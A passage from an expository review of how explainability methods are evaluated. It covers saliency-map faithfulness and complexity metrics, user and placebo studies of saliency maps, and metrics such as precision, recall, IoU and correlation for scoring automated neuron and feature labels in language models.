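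Gomez and colleagues sharpened a saliency map for a photograph of a bird to different degrees without changing the ranking of its pixels. The resulting maps range from a broad glow to a small bright spot, but all have the same deletion and insertion scores.

### Scores that use the size of the weights

Bhatt and colleagues' own faithfulness score does take the size of the weights into account. It is the correlation, across many sets of features, between the total weight the map gives a set and how far the output falls when that set is replaced with neutral values. The table shows this score and the others for the four-feature example.

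| Map | Weights | Entropy | Gini | Deletion (lower is better) | Correlation | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contributions | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared | 0.533, 0.3, 0.133, 0.033 | 1.08 | 0.42 | 0.375 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Squared twice | 0.723, 0.229, 0.045, 0.003 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.375 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| All weight on the top feature | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 to 0.475 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
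| Reverse order | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.28 | 0.25 | 0.625 | −1 | 0.8 |

The one-feature map has a range of deletion scores because three of its features tie, and the score depends on which of them is deleted first.

Both faithfulness scores detect the reversed map, but entropy and the Gini index do not. The faithfulness scores are much less sensitive to exaggeration. Squaring the weights twice produces a total error of 0.65 but lowers the correlation only to 0.92. The map with equal weights has a smaller total error, 0.4, but its correlation is undefined because a correlation requires the weights to vary. A map can do better on the correlation score by overstating differences between features than by leaving them out.

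Gomez and colleagues proposed a similar correction for images. They correlate each region's saliency score with the change in the model's output when that region is removed or restored. For six explanation methods applied to one bird classifier, the correlations were between 0.31 and 0.57 for deletion and between −0.12 and −0.04 for insertion. In the insertion test, a region's brightness on the map was almost unrelated to how much the region mattered. Gomez and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are bad, since nobody had designed them to pass this test. But a viewer who sees one region marked twice as brightly as another will probably assume that it mattered more, and perhaps twice as much.

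### How reliable faithfulness scores are

Removing pixels, like placing the grey box over the bird's wing, produces images unlike those the model was trained on. Gomez and colleagues found that when 40% of an image was blacked out, the classifier's internal representation of it was already far from that of any ordinary photograph. Blurring shifted the representation less.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested how much this matters. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and explained its decisions on 10,000 test images with four saliency methods, using an edge detector as a baseline. To score the maps, they removed up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most or the least important, and replaced them with either the dataset's average color or random colors.

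These choices changed which method ranked highest. When the most important pixels were replaced first, gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, ranked highest with average colors, but SHAP ranked highest with random ones. When the least important pixels were replaced first, the ranking reversed, and the edge detector scored highest for faithfulness to the network even though its map contains no information about the network. Tomsett and colleagues think this is because an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of uniform color, and replacing these with the average color removes little that the network needs.

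They also used Krippendorff's alpha to check whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and some were below 0.1. Different metrics also gave high scores to different maps. For SHAP, a pixel-by-pixel faithfulness score had a correlation of 0.00 with the score for removing the most important pixels first.

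Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and present their results as a warning about what can go wrong, not as a general finding. More recent evidence is more encouraging. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on four models that read documents such as receipts and forms, using eight datasets and 17 metrics. Five of the faithfulness metrics ranked the methods very similarly. Two others, Monotonicity and Infidelity, agreed with none of the rest, and Saifullah and colleagues advise against relying on them.

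The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because Saifullah and colleagues compared rankings based on averages over whole datasets, which can be stable even when the scores of individual maps are not. Tomsett and colleagues studied the scores of individual maps, which is the relevant case for someone deciding whether to trust the map of one loan application or one scan.

Agreement between metrics is also weaker evidence when the metrics share a procedure. In DocXEval, the best method for faithfulness was Occlusion, which covers part of the input with neutral values and measures how much the output changes. Most of the faithfulness metrics work in much the same way, and Saifullah and colleagues used the same neutral values for the methods and the metrics. This probably gives Occlusion an advantage, but it cannot fully explain the results, because a method that reads off the model's attention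 weights also ranked near the top.

### When a short explanation is correct

A concentrated explanation can also be correct, because some decisions depend on very little. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank's model that denies someone a large loan because they have no credit history. The applicant has a job and a bank account, and a credit history alone would reverse the decision.

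Sun and colleagues turn this into a measure, the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV). One version starts with the applicant's data and replaces features with typical values, such as the population average. The SEV is the smallest number of replacements that reverses the decision. Another version starts with the typical values and counts how many of the applicant's own values are needed to produce the decision. Unlike entropy, both versions require running the model on every combination they consider, so a low SEV reflects how the model behaves.

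On the German credit data, four ordinary models had access to 20 features. When all the features were set to typical values, restoring one of the applicant's own values was usually enough to produce the decision, with averages between 1.00 and 1.10. Reversing the decision from the applicant's actual data took an average of 1.3 to 1.7 replacements, but on a dataset of home equity loans from FICO, a credit scoring company, reversing one model's decisions took about four.

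A low SEV means that changing a few features is enough to change a decision, not that the other features had no influence. In another of Sun and colleagues' examples, a model classifies an applicant as high-risk. The applicant rents, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and has only a high school education. Changing the housing status and the loan amount would reverse the decision, but so would changing the loan amount and the education level. Both explanations are short and correct, but an applicant who received only the first might conclude that education did not affect the decision.

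The top features of an attribution also don't always provide the shortest explanation. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Sun and colleagues replaced features in the order ranked by SHAP or LIME, another attribution method. On average, they had to replace about half of the model's seven features before its prediction changed, more than the SEV search needed.

### Measuring the trade-off between simplicity and faithfulness

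A simple map of a complicated model's behavior has to leave something out. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, try to measure how much. They define a map's complexity as its average spatial frequency, meaning how rapidly its values change from one pixel to the next, so a speckled map is more complex than a smooth one.

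They use the plain gradient as the reference for faithfulness because it comes directly from the model. Many other methods produce smoother maps because they in effect explain a smoother stand-in for the model. The "explanation gap" is the difference between a method's average frequency and the plain gradient's. The table gives their results for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, averaged over 1,000 images.

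| Method | Complexity | Explanation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.263 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.253 | 0.010 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.294 | 0.031 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.133 | 0.130 |

Grad-CAM produces by far the simplest maps and has by far the largest gap, but this trade-off is partly built into the definitions. For any method smoother than the plain gradient, complexity and gap must add up to the plain gradient's complexity, here 0.263, apart from rounding. Making such a method's maps simpler therefore lowers their measured faithfulness by the same amount.

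The gap is also a loose test of faithfulness, because two maps can have the same average frequency but highlight different parts of the image. On a vision transformer, a different type of image classifier, Guided Backpropagation had a gap of 0.000. Its maps were therefore about as speckled as the plain gradient's, but they could still have been wrong.

Changing the model gave a more useful result. ReLU's abrupt switch at zero makes gradients noisy, so Mehrpanah and colleagues trained one small network with ReLU and another with a smoother function. To keep the comparison fair, they stopped training according to a cap on accuracy. The complexity of the plain gradient map fell from 0.390 with ReLU to 0.202 with the smoother function. The gap stayed at 0, as it must for the plain gradient. The second map is simpler because the model it explains is smoother, so no detail had to be left out of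 the explanation.

Sun and colleagues achieve something similar by penalizing high SEV during training. On an income-prediction dataset, this made one feature enough to explain every positive prediction, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Both approaches make concentrated or smooth explanations more accurate, whereas squaring the weights of a finished map only makes it look simpler.

Grad-CAM also shows how a readability score can reward coarse maps. Mesgari and colleagues designed a score called MST-C, which is high when the brightest pixels form a few tight clusters in a small area. Grad-CAM averaged 265 on one network and 198 on another, while standard versions of the other methods scored between 116 and 145. Grad-CAM scores higher largely because it enlarges a coarse grid, typically 7 × 7, to the size of the image, which produces smooth blobs.

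Mesgari and colleagues tested this by making another method progressively coarser. The MST-C score peaked at 308, well past where they thought the maps looked best. They acknowledge that MST-C favors blobs and that they have not yet tested it with users. They also say it is unrelated to faithfulness, and they found no consistent correlation between it and ROAD, a faithfulness score based on removing pixels.

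### Separate scores or one ranking

Reporting complexity separately, as Bhatt et al. and Mesgari et al. intend, lets readers decide how much it should count. *Unifying VXAI* reports that most studies keep their scores separate, but some recent ones combine them into a single number, using methods such as a weighted sum or a harmonic mean. The review found no consensus on how to combine them.

*Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) tested explanation methods on networks that estimate the decade of a temperature map. It scored each method on five properties, relative to a random explanation map. Integrated Gradients and two related methods did well on faithfulness and complexity but worse on randomization tests, while plain gradients and similar methods showed the opposite pattern. A single total would hide this difference, which a climate scientist would need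 to know to choose between the methods.

Combining the scores can also put the wrong map first. Suppose a benchmark averaged the Gini index and the correlation in the four-feature table. The true contributions would score 0.63, the squared weights 0.70, the weights squared twice 0.75, and the map with all its weight on one feature 0.76. A harmonic mean would give the same order. The true map would beat the squared one only if the correlation counted for more than 91% of the combined score. Below that share, a developer could improve a perfectly faithful method's ranking by squaring its weights.

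In DocXEval, Saifullah and colleagues average the methods' ranks within each of four criteria, including faithfulness and complexity, and report the four results separately instead of calculating a total of this kind. Readers can therefore see that LIME is among the best methods for complexity but not among the top four for faithfulness, while Integrated Gradients is in the top four for faithfulness.

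Three of the four complexity metrics in DocXEval, including entropy and sparseness, do not use the model, and they agree moderately with one another. The fourth, Effective Complexity, requires changing the input and running the model again, and it has little or no correlation with the other three. So a map can look concentrated without showing a small set of features on which the model depends.

Saifullah and colleagues call Occlusion the most reliable method overall, partly because its maps are concise, and they count it against Integrated Gradients that its maps spread importance across the whole document. But the methods give conflicting results about what the models rely on. When one model classified documents by type, Integrated Gradients indicated that it relied mainly on the text, while the attention weights put up to 80% of the most important features in the page image. If the model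 does use words from all over the page, a map that spreads importance across the page is correct, and the fact that it is hard to read is not evidence that it is unreliable.

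## A user study of three kinds of saliency map

Entropy and sparseness are supposed to show how easy a saliency map is to read, but they are calculated without testing any readers. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of map on people and scored the same methods with standard metrics. The methods were Grad-CAM, which produces soft patches of color; Guided Backpropagation, which produces outlines; and LIME, which hides parts of the image to see how the output changes, then picks out the sections that matter most. Guided Backpropagation had the lowest entropy and did best on most of the metrics. But people who used its maps did not trust them more than the other participants trusted theirs, and people who used Grad-CAM were slightly better at judging the classifier's accuracy.

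### Estimating a classifier's accuracy

The classifier was ResNet50, and the researchers chose 12 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random. They recruited graduates in information or communication technology, who may one day have to assess AI models at work. About half had no experience with saliency maps. Each participant used only one kind of map and had to pass a comprehension test first. The number of participants is 166 in the abstract and results tables but 168 in the methods section, a difference too small to affect the conclusions.

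For each class, participants saw three photographs with their maps. They then estimated what percentage of the class the classifier gets right, and guessed which of six more photographs it would classify correctly. At the end, they rated their trust and satisfaction on five-point scales.

The seven metrics were deletion, insertion, entropy, sparseness, monotonicity, average sensitivity and the energy pointing game. Monotonicity is the correlation between the map's values and the model's output as pixels are restored. Average sensitivity is how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. The energy pointing game measures the share of the map's weight that falls inside a box drawn around the object.

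| Measure | Better if | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | higher | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion | lower | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity | higher | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Entropy | lower | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |
| Sparseness | disputed | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Average sensitivity | lower | 0.91 | 1.67 | 0.90 |
| Energy pointing game | higher | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
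| Error in estimated accuracy (points) | lower | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong guesses about images | lower | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | – | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | – | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | – | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

Guided Backpropagation scored best on deletion, monotonicity, entropy and the energy pointing game. The gap in entropy is larger than it looks, because entropy is logarithmic. A map that spread all its weight equally over about 10,900 pixels would have an entropy of 9.30, while one that spread it over about 36,000 pixels would have an entropy of 10.49.

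Grad-CAM users estimated the classifier's accuracy best. The average error was 2.2 percentage points larger with Guided Backpropagation and 3.2 points larger with LIME. The advantage over Guided Backpropagation is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 4.2 points. The two groups also did not differ significantly in their guesses about individual images.

Part of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from how the researchers displayed the maps. The photograph was clearly visible behind the Grad-CAM maps, faint behind the LIME maps and absent behind the Guided Backpropagation maps. All participants could see the original photograph just above the map, but only those using Grad-CAM could see at a glance which part of the bird lay under a bright patch. The study also had no group without maps, so it cannot show whether any of the three helped. Participants were wrong on about 37 to 40%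 of the images, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues registered a prediction that people would prefer Guided Backpropagation and do better with it, on the theory that human vision favors edges over surfaces. They later decided that research on edges was too mixed to support this prediction and replaced it with open questions. Contrary to the prediction, Grad-CAM users were more accurate than Guided Backpropagation users, and trust in the two kinds of map differed by only 0.01. The confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.36 to 0.33, so a difference of up to about a third of a point in either direction remains possible.

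### Choosing a method by its scores

Kares and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive but suggest that Guided Backpropagation may be the better choice for regulatory audits and safety-critical applications, where faithfulness matters most. This seems like bad advice, because none of their seven metrics tests whether a map depends on what the model has learned, which is where Guided Backpropagation is weakest.

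Its good deletion score may only reflect the general disruption caused by covering a bird's edges, and an outline naturally falls inside a box around the object. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) shows that a map can score well on localization without containing any information about the detector. On a test of whether a map's brightest point falls in the right region, a plain edge map scored 0.650, higher than every explanation method that produced a map for all 200 images.

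Hanwei Zhang, who worked on the user study, also co-wrote *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns, 2025), which compares methods and metrics. It concludes that existing evaluations rest on implicit assumptions and do not compare saliency maps fairly.

### Is a low sparseness score good?

Kares and colleagues treat low sparseness as good, so Grad-CAM does best on that metric. They describe the score as counting the non-zero values in a map, which would mean that a low score indicates a concise map. But Guided Backpropagation has the highest score of the three, even though it leaves many pixels at exactly 0.

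The results make more sense if the sparseness score is the Gini index, which rises as a map becomes more concentrated, so Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) count a high value as good in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. Sparseness and entropy would then rank the three methods in the same order, from Guided Backpropagation as the most concentrated to Grad-CAM as the least. Under Kares and colleagues' interpretation, Guided Backpropagation would be the most concise method by entropy but the least concise by sparseness.

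If the score is the Gini index, Guided Backpropagation leads on five of the seven metrics instead of four, and Grad-CAM leads only on insertion. The metric results then differ even more from the user results.

The correction also affects a second analysis, in which Kares and colleagues asked whether participants estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps had better scores. They tested each of the seven metrics in each of the three groups and found 12 significant associations. Five of these went in the expected direction under their reading of sparseness. Reversing that reading raises the number to seven.

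In the Guided Backpropagation group, more concentrated maps then go with better estimates, whether concentration is measured by entropy or sparseness. In the Grad-CAM group, lower entropy goes with worse estimates. This weakens the study's conclusion that complexity metrics mostly don't match human understanding, and its warning that developers may have to choose between the metrics and human understanding.

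Neither version deserves much weight. With 12 classes, each metric has only 12 values per group, and the analysis accounted for differences between participants but not for other differences between classes. If kingfishers, for example, were both easy to outline and easy to judge, sharp maps would be linked to good estimates even if the maps had no effect on the estimates.

### Comparing sharp and diffuse maps

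People may react more strongly to sharpness when they can compare maps. Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students plain gradient maps from three models, mixed in random order. One model had ordinary training. Another had adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the model and tends to produce sparser gradients. The third had adversarial training plus a step that smooths the signals inside the network. On CIFAR-10, the average Gini index of the maps was 0.49 for the ordinary model, 0.68 for the second and 0.67 for the third.

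Participants rated how strongly they agreed that, based on the explanation, they trusted the model's classification. Average agreement was 2.02 out of 5 for the ordinary model's diffuse maps, 3.08 for the adversarially trained model's maps and 3.14 for the smoothed model's. When participants saw the maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed model's map the most comprehensible and only 15% chose the ordinary model's. They often described the diffuse maps as too noisy.

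The ordinary model was the most accurate on unaltered images, at 90.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 81% for the other two. Its maps scored almost as well on ROAD, a measure of faithfulness, with 0.20 against 0.23 and 0.24. Trust rose by a full point even though the models were less accurate on unaltered images and their maps' faithfulness scores had barely changed. The adversarially trained models resisted attacks far better, but participants could not see this from the maps.

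The experiment does not isolate sharpness, because each kind of map came from a different model. The sparser maps may have been good explanations of models whose gradients were sparser. The mistake would then be trusting a classification because its map is tidy. To separate the effect of sharpness from that of the model, researchers would need to show maps of one model that differ only in sharpness, such as a map before and after squaring its weights.

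There are at least two ways to reconcile this result with the study by Kares and colleagues, which found no difference in trust. Each of their participants saw only one kind of map and had nothing to compare it with. Also, none of their three methods produces speckled maps like a plain gradient's, so all three may have looked clear enough. More generally, Kares and colleagues cite a review by Rong and colleagues in which only about half of the studies comparing explanations with no explanation or a placebo found that the explanations increased trust.

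Researchers' own preferences also affect which maps reach the public. After a pilot study, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) dropped plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP from *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* because the maps were too noisy to be useful. This was reasonable for a study of usefulness, but the main experiment therefore tested only maps that already looked clear.

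### Placebo maps

A placebo map looks like an explanation but does not depend on the classifier. Comparing it with a real map shows whether people benefit from information about the model or only from having something to look at.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used such a control in an experiment with 1,150 online participants. People studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted its answers on seven new images without maps, and repeated this twice with new examples. Removing the maps for the test matters because people could otherwise get the answer from a map without having learned how the classifier works. One group saw no maps at all, and the placebo group saw maps of the parts of an image that tend to catch the eye.

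In one of the experiment's three tasks, a classifier told huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass. In the final round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted the classifier's answers correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people without maps and 61.4% for the placebo group. So real maps can teach people something about a model that a placebo does not.

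The other tasks gave weaker results. Several methods helped when the classifier sorted leaves into two plant families. Plain gradients were among the best, though they had helped little on the husky task. A coarse patch may be enough to point out snow, but leaf veins require finer detail. No method helped significantly when the classifier confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which parts of an image the classifier used but not what it detected there, which is little use when the highlighted parts of both animals look alike.

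They also say that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their results do not clearly show this. Compared with the group without maps, the placebo group did slightly worse on huskies and foxes and slightly better on leaves.

Colin and colleagues then compared each method's usefulness with its scores. On the two tasks where maps helped, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. The researchers measured a map's complexity by how well it compresses as a JPEG file. Simpler maps were more useful on the husky task, but the results on leaves were inconclusive. Simplicity therefore seems to help in some cases, but benchmark designers cannot assume that it always does.

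Nguyen and colleagues found a placebo heatmap much harder to outperform. They showed 320 lay participants photographs with the classifier's answer and confidence score, and asked them to decide whether each answer was right. The classifier had labelled some photographs correctly and others incorrectly, and some had been altered to fool it. Some participants also saw a heatmap. One group's heatmaps were the placebo, produced by a separate program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph and uses no information from the classifier.

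| What participants saw besides the confidence score | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Placebo map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for small sets of pixels that make the classifier as confident as possible. On ImageNet, the differences between it, Grad-CAM and the placebo were not significant. On dog breeds, people who saw its maps did significantly worse than people who saw only the confidence score or the placebo.

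When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the unaltered images to match ImageNet as a whole, people with heatmaps outperformed people with only the confidence score by up to about 4 points. But the placebo also improved performance, so at least part of the benefit does not require any information about the classifier.

The two experiments probably had different results because the classifier's evidence lay in different places. Nguyen and colleagues observe that heatmaps often highlight the main object, whether or not the classifier is right. In those cases, a program that finds the main object will produce a similar map. In the husky task, the important evidence was in the background, where people would not have expected it, so they could learn something new from the real map.

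Neither Colin and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues measured trust, so their experiments cannot show whether a placebo map is as reassuring as a real one. Other placebo studies offer suggestive evidence. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2019 experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which meaningless explanations made it harder for 60 participants to judge how well a system performed. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested written explanations and found no significant difference in confidence between people who read the right explanation and people who read one meant for another case.

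### Spotting wrong answers and defective models

A map would be especially valuable if it helped people notice when the classifier was wrong. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of 68 user studies, notes that saliency maps have often raised people's reported trust in an AI without improving how well they work with it, though the effects vary.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

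Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, meaning that people given an explanation tend to believe the prediction. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, because the researchers had hidden the class names and such a group would have had no basis for judging. People may be inclined to say yes even without an explanation. Either way, the maps did little to help them tell good predictions from bad ones.

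Another task showed participants maps for four possible classes of the same photograph, without naming the classes. Participants chose the class they thought was correct and the one they thought the model had predicted. With Grad-CAM, they found the correct class 71.2% of the time on birds the model had classified correctly, but only 26.4% of the time on birds it had misclassified, about the same as guessing. They still identified the model's prediction for the misclassified birds 53.6% of the time, roughly twice the rate expected from guessing. The maps therefore helped participants identify the model's choice but not judge whether it was right, as one should expect from partly faithful maps of a model that makes mistakes.

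A map can also reflect the model's calculation exactly and still be hard to use. BagNet, another system in the study, gives every class a heatmap and predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest total. Participants only had to pick the map with the most red and the least blue to identify BagNet's prediction. They identified it for 50.4% of the birds BagNet classified correctly and 30.0% of those it misclassified, perhaps because the maps for its top classes looked so alike.

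Participants still valued explanations. On average, they said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one.

People can also use maps to look for defects in a model. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw photographs, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of map, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Some models had defects, such as mislabeled training data or a randomized top layer. Participants firmly rejected the defective models, mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong and rarely because of the maps.

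One defective model had learned to rely on the background. Among people who saw plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating fell from 4 for a normal model to 2 for this one, but it stayed at 3 among those who saw Integrated Gradients. Most participants in all three groups noticed the problem, saying that the map did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. Their ratings still varied widely, and some recommended the model anyway.

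## The "pets" neuron: labels that are too narrow or too broad

Entropy and sparseness scores reward concentrated saliency maps, but not all scores for feature labels reward specificity. Some popular metrics give a perfect score to labels that are too narrow, and others to labels that are too broad.

### One model labels another

A language model has too many internal units for people to label by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

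1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 on which the neuron activates most strongly.
2. Show GPT-4 these texts, with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word), and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the description to a second model, the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some test texts without seeing the real values.
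4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the label's score.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations. OpenAI reports in its summary under the same title that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of labels scored poorly.

Researchers now apply similar methods to sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that translate the activity in one layer of a model into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Anthropic found its "Golden Gate Bridge" feature with one. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) calls labeling features from their strongest activations the dominant approach.

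Scoring labels costs more than writing them. In 2024, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million features of GPT-2, compared with $1,300 for its own pipeline, which uses an open model and simpler tests. The expense encourages researchers to test each label on only a few inputs, and the inputs they choose can determine which mistakes they find.

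### Four labels for one neuron

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the two kinds of mistake with a made-up neuron. The neuron activates on two images of dogs and one of a cat, but not on images of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo, so the correct label is "pet".

Let A be the set of images that activate the neuron and L the set of images that fit the label. Four common scores compare the two sets:

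$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|L|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A|}$$

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A \cup L|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap L|}{|A| + |L|}$$

Precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the label. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Some papers swap "precision" and "recall" because they treat the neuron as a detector for the concept, whereas here the label is a prediction of when the neuron activates.

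| Label | Images that fit | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Precision gives "dog", "cat" and "pet" the same perfect score, because both dogs and the cat activate the neuron. Someone who relied on precision could choose "cat", the most specific of the four labels, and never learn that the neuron responds to dogs. Recall has the opposite fault, because it gives "animal" a perfect score and would do the same for "thing". Only IoU and F1 score "pet" above the other three labels. They always rank labels in the same order, because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

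When the correct label is not among the candidates, IoU is less informative. On these six images, "dog" scores higher than "animal", but on a set of one dog, two cats and a bear, "animal" would score 0.75 and "dog" 0.33. The ranking of two imperfect labels can therefore depend on the mix of test images, and most real labels are imperfect.

Many studies with human raters measure only recall. Researchers show raters the images that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the label describes them. This saves work because nobody has to check the thousands of images that leave the neuron inactive, but it also means that raters never see those images, including the bear. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that most crowdsourced evaluations of neuron labels have this limitation.

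### Deleting and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues designed two sanity checks, modeled on the randomization tests for saliency maps, to find out which scores can detect each mistake. Both checks need a unit whose correct concept is known and a list of the inputs that contain that concept.

The missing labels test removes each input from the list with a probability of one half. The shortened list imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "dog" for the pets neuron. The extra labels test adds other inputs at random until the list is about twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animal". Either change makes the list a worse description of the unit, so the score should fall. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units in each test.

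They ran the tests in eight settings:

- output units and hidden units of image classifiers trained on ImageNet;
- output units and hidden units of a classifier trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes;
- two sets of units trained to detect attributes of birds, such as wing color;
- the output units for the 500 most common tokens in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL.

They also simulated ideal neurons that matched their concepts perfectly. Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off for counting an input as a match varies. The table gives the share of units whose score fell, averaged across the eight settings, for the five metrics that passed and five that did not.

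| Metric | Score fell when labels were missing | Score fell when labels were extra |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

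The results for precision and recall follow from their definitions. Deleting half of the list at random removes about half of the correct matches and half of the wrong ones, so precision stays the same on average. Random variation lowered it for 46% of units, which is close to half. Adding inputs to the list cannot remove a match, so recall cannot fall.

Accuracy, the share of all inputs on which the label and the unit agree, fails for a different reason. Most inputs neither fit the label nor activate the unit, and these easy agreements dominate the score. If an ideal neuron responds to a fraction γ of inputs, deleting half of the positive labels lowers accuracy by only γ/2, or 0.00005 for a feature that is active on one input in 10,000. F1 falls by a third however rare the concept is. Accuracy's insensitivity matters most for sparse autoencoders, because researchers train their features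 to activate rarely.

Randomly deleting images only crudely imitates a narrower concept, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier with real subclasses and superclasses from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The same metrics passed. Some individual results were weaker than the averages, however. For the output units of the Places365 classifier, F1 and IoU fell for only 57% of units when labels were missing. In a separate test, cosine similarity almost completely lost its ability to pick out correct labels when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of units, a change that makes no functional difference. They recommend ordinary correlation instead.

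In a second experiment, they scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. A result of 1 means that every correct pairing beat every incorrect one. On an ImageNet classifier with its 1,000 original classes as candidates, recall scored 0.999. When they added 400 broader classes, as both units and labels, recall fell to 0.083, while correlation fell only from 1.000 to 0.940. Recall can therefore look excellent on a benchmark that includes no overly broad labels. Precision scored 0.859 with the broader classes, close to F1's 0.876, even though it had failed the missing labels test. The experiment evidently tested for overly broad labels much more severely than for overly narrow ones.

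### Why strong activations favor vague labels

Correlation passes both checks when the test inputs are a fair sample, but the score that made automated labeling popular doesn't use one. In the "top-and-random" version of Bills and colleagues' score, half of the test texts are ones that strongly activate the neuron, and the rest are drawn at random from the corpus. They included the strongly activating texts because neurons activate so rarely that a small random sample might contain no activations.

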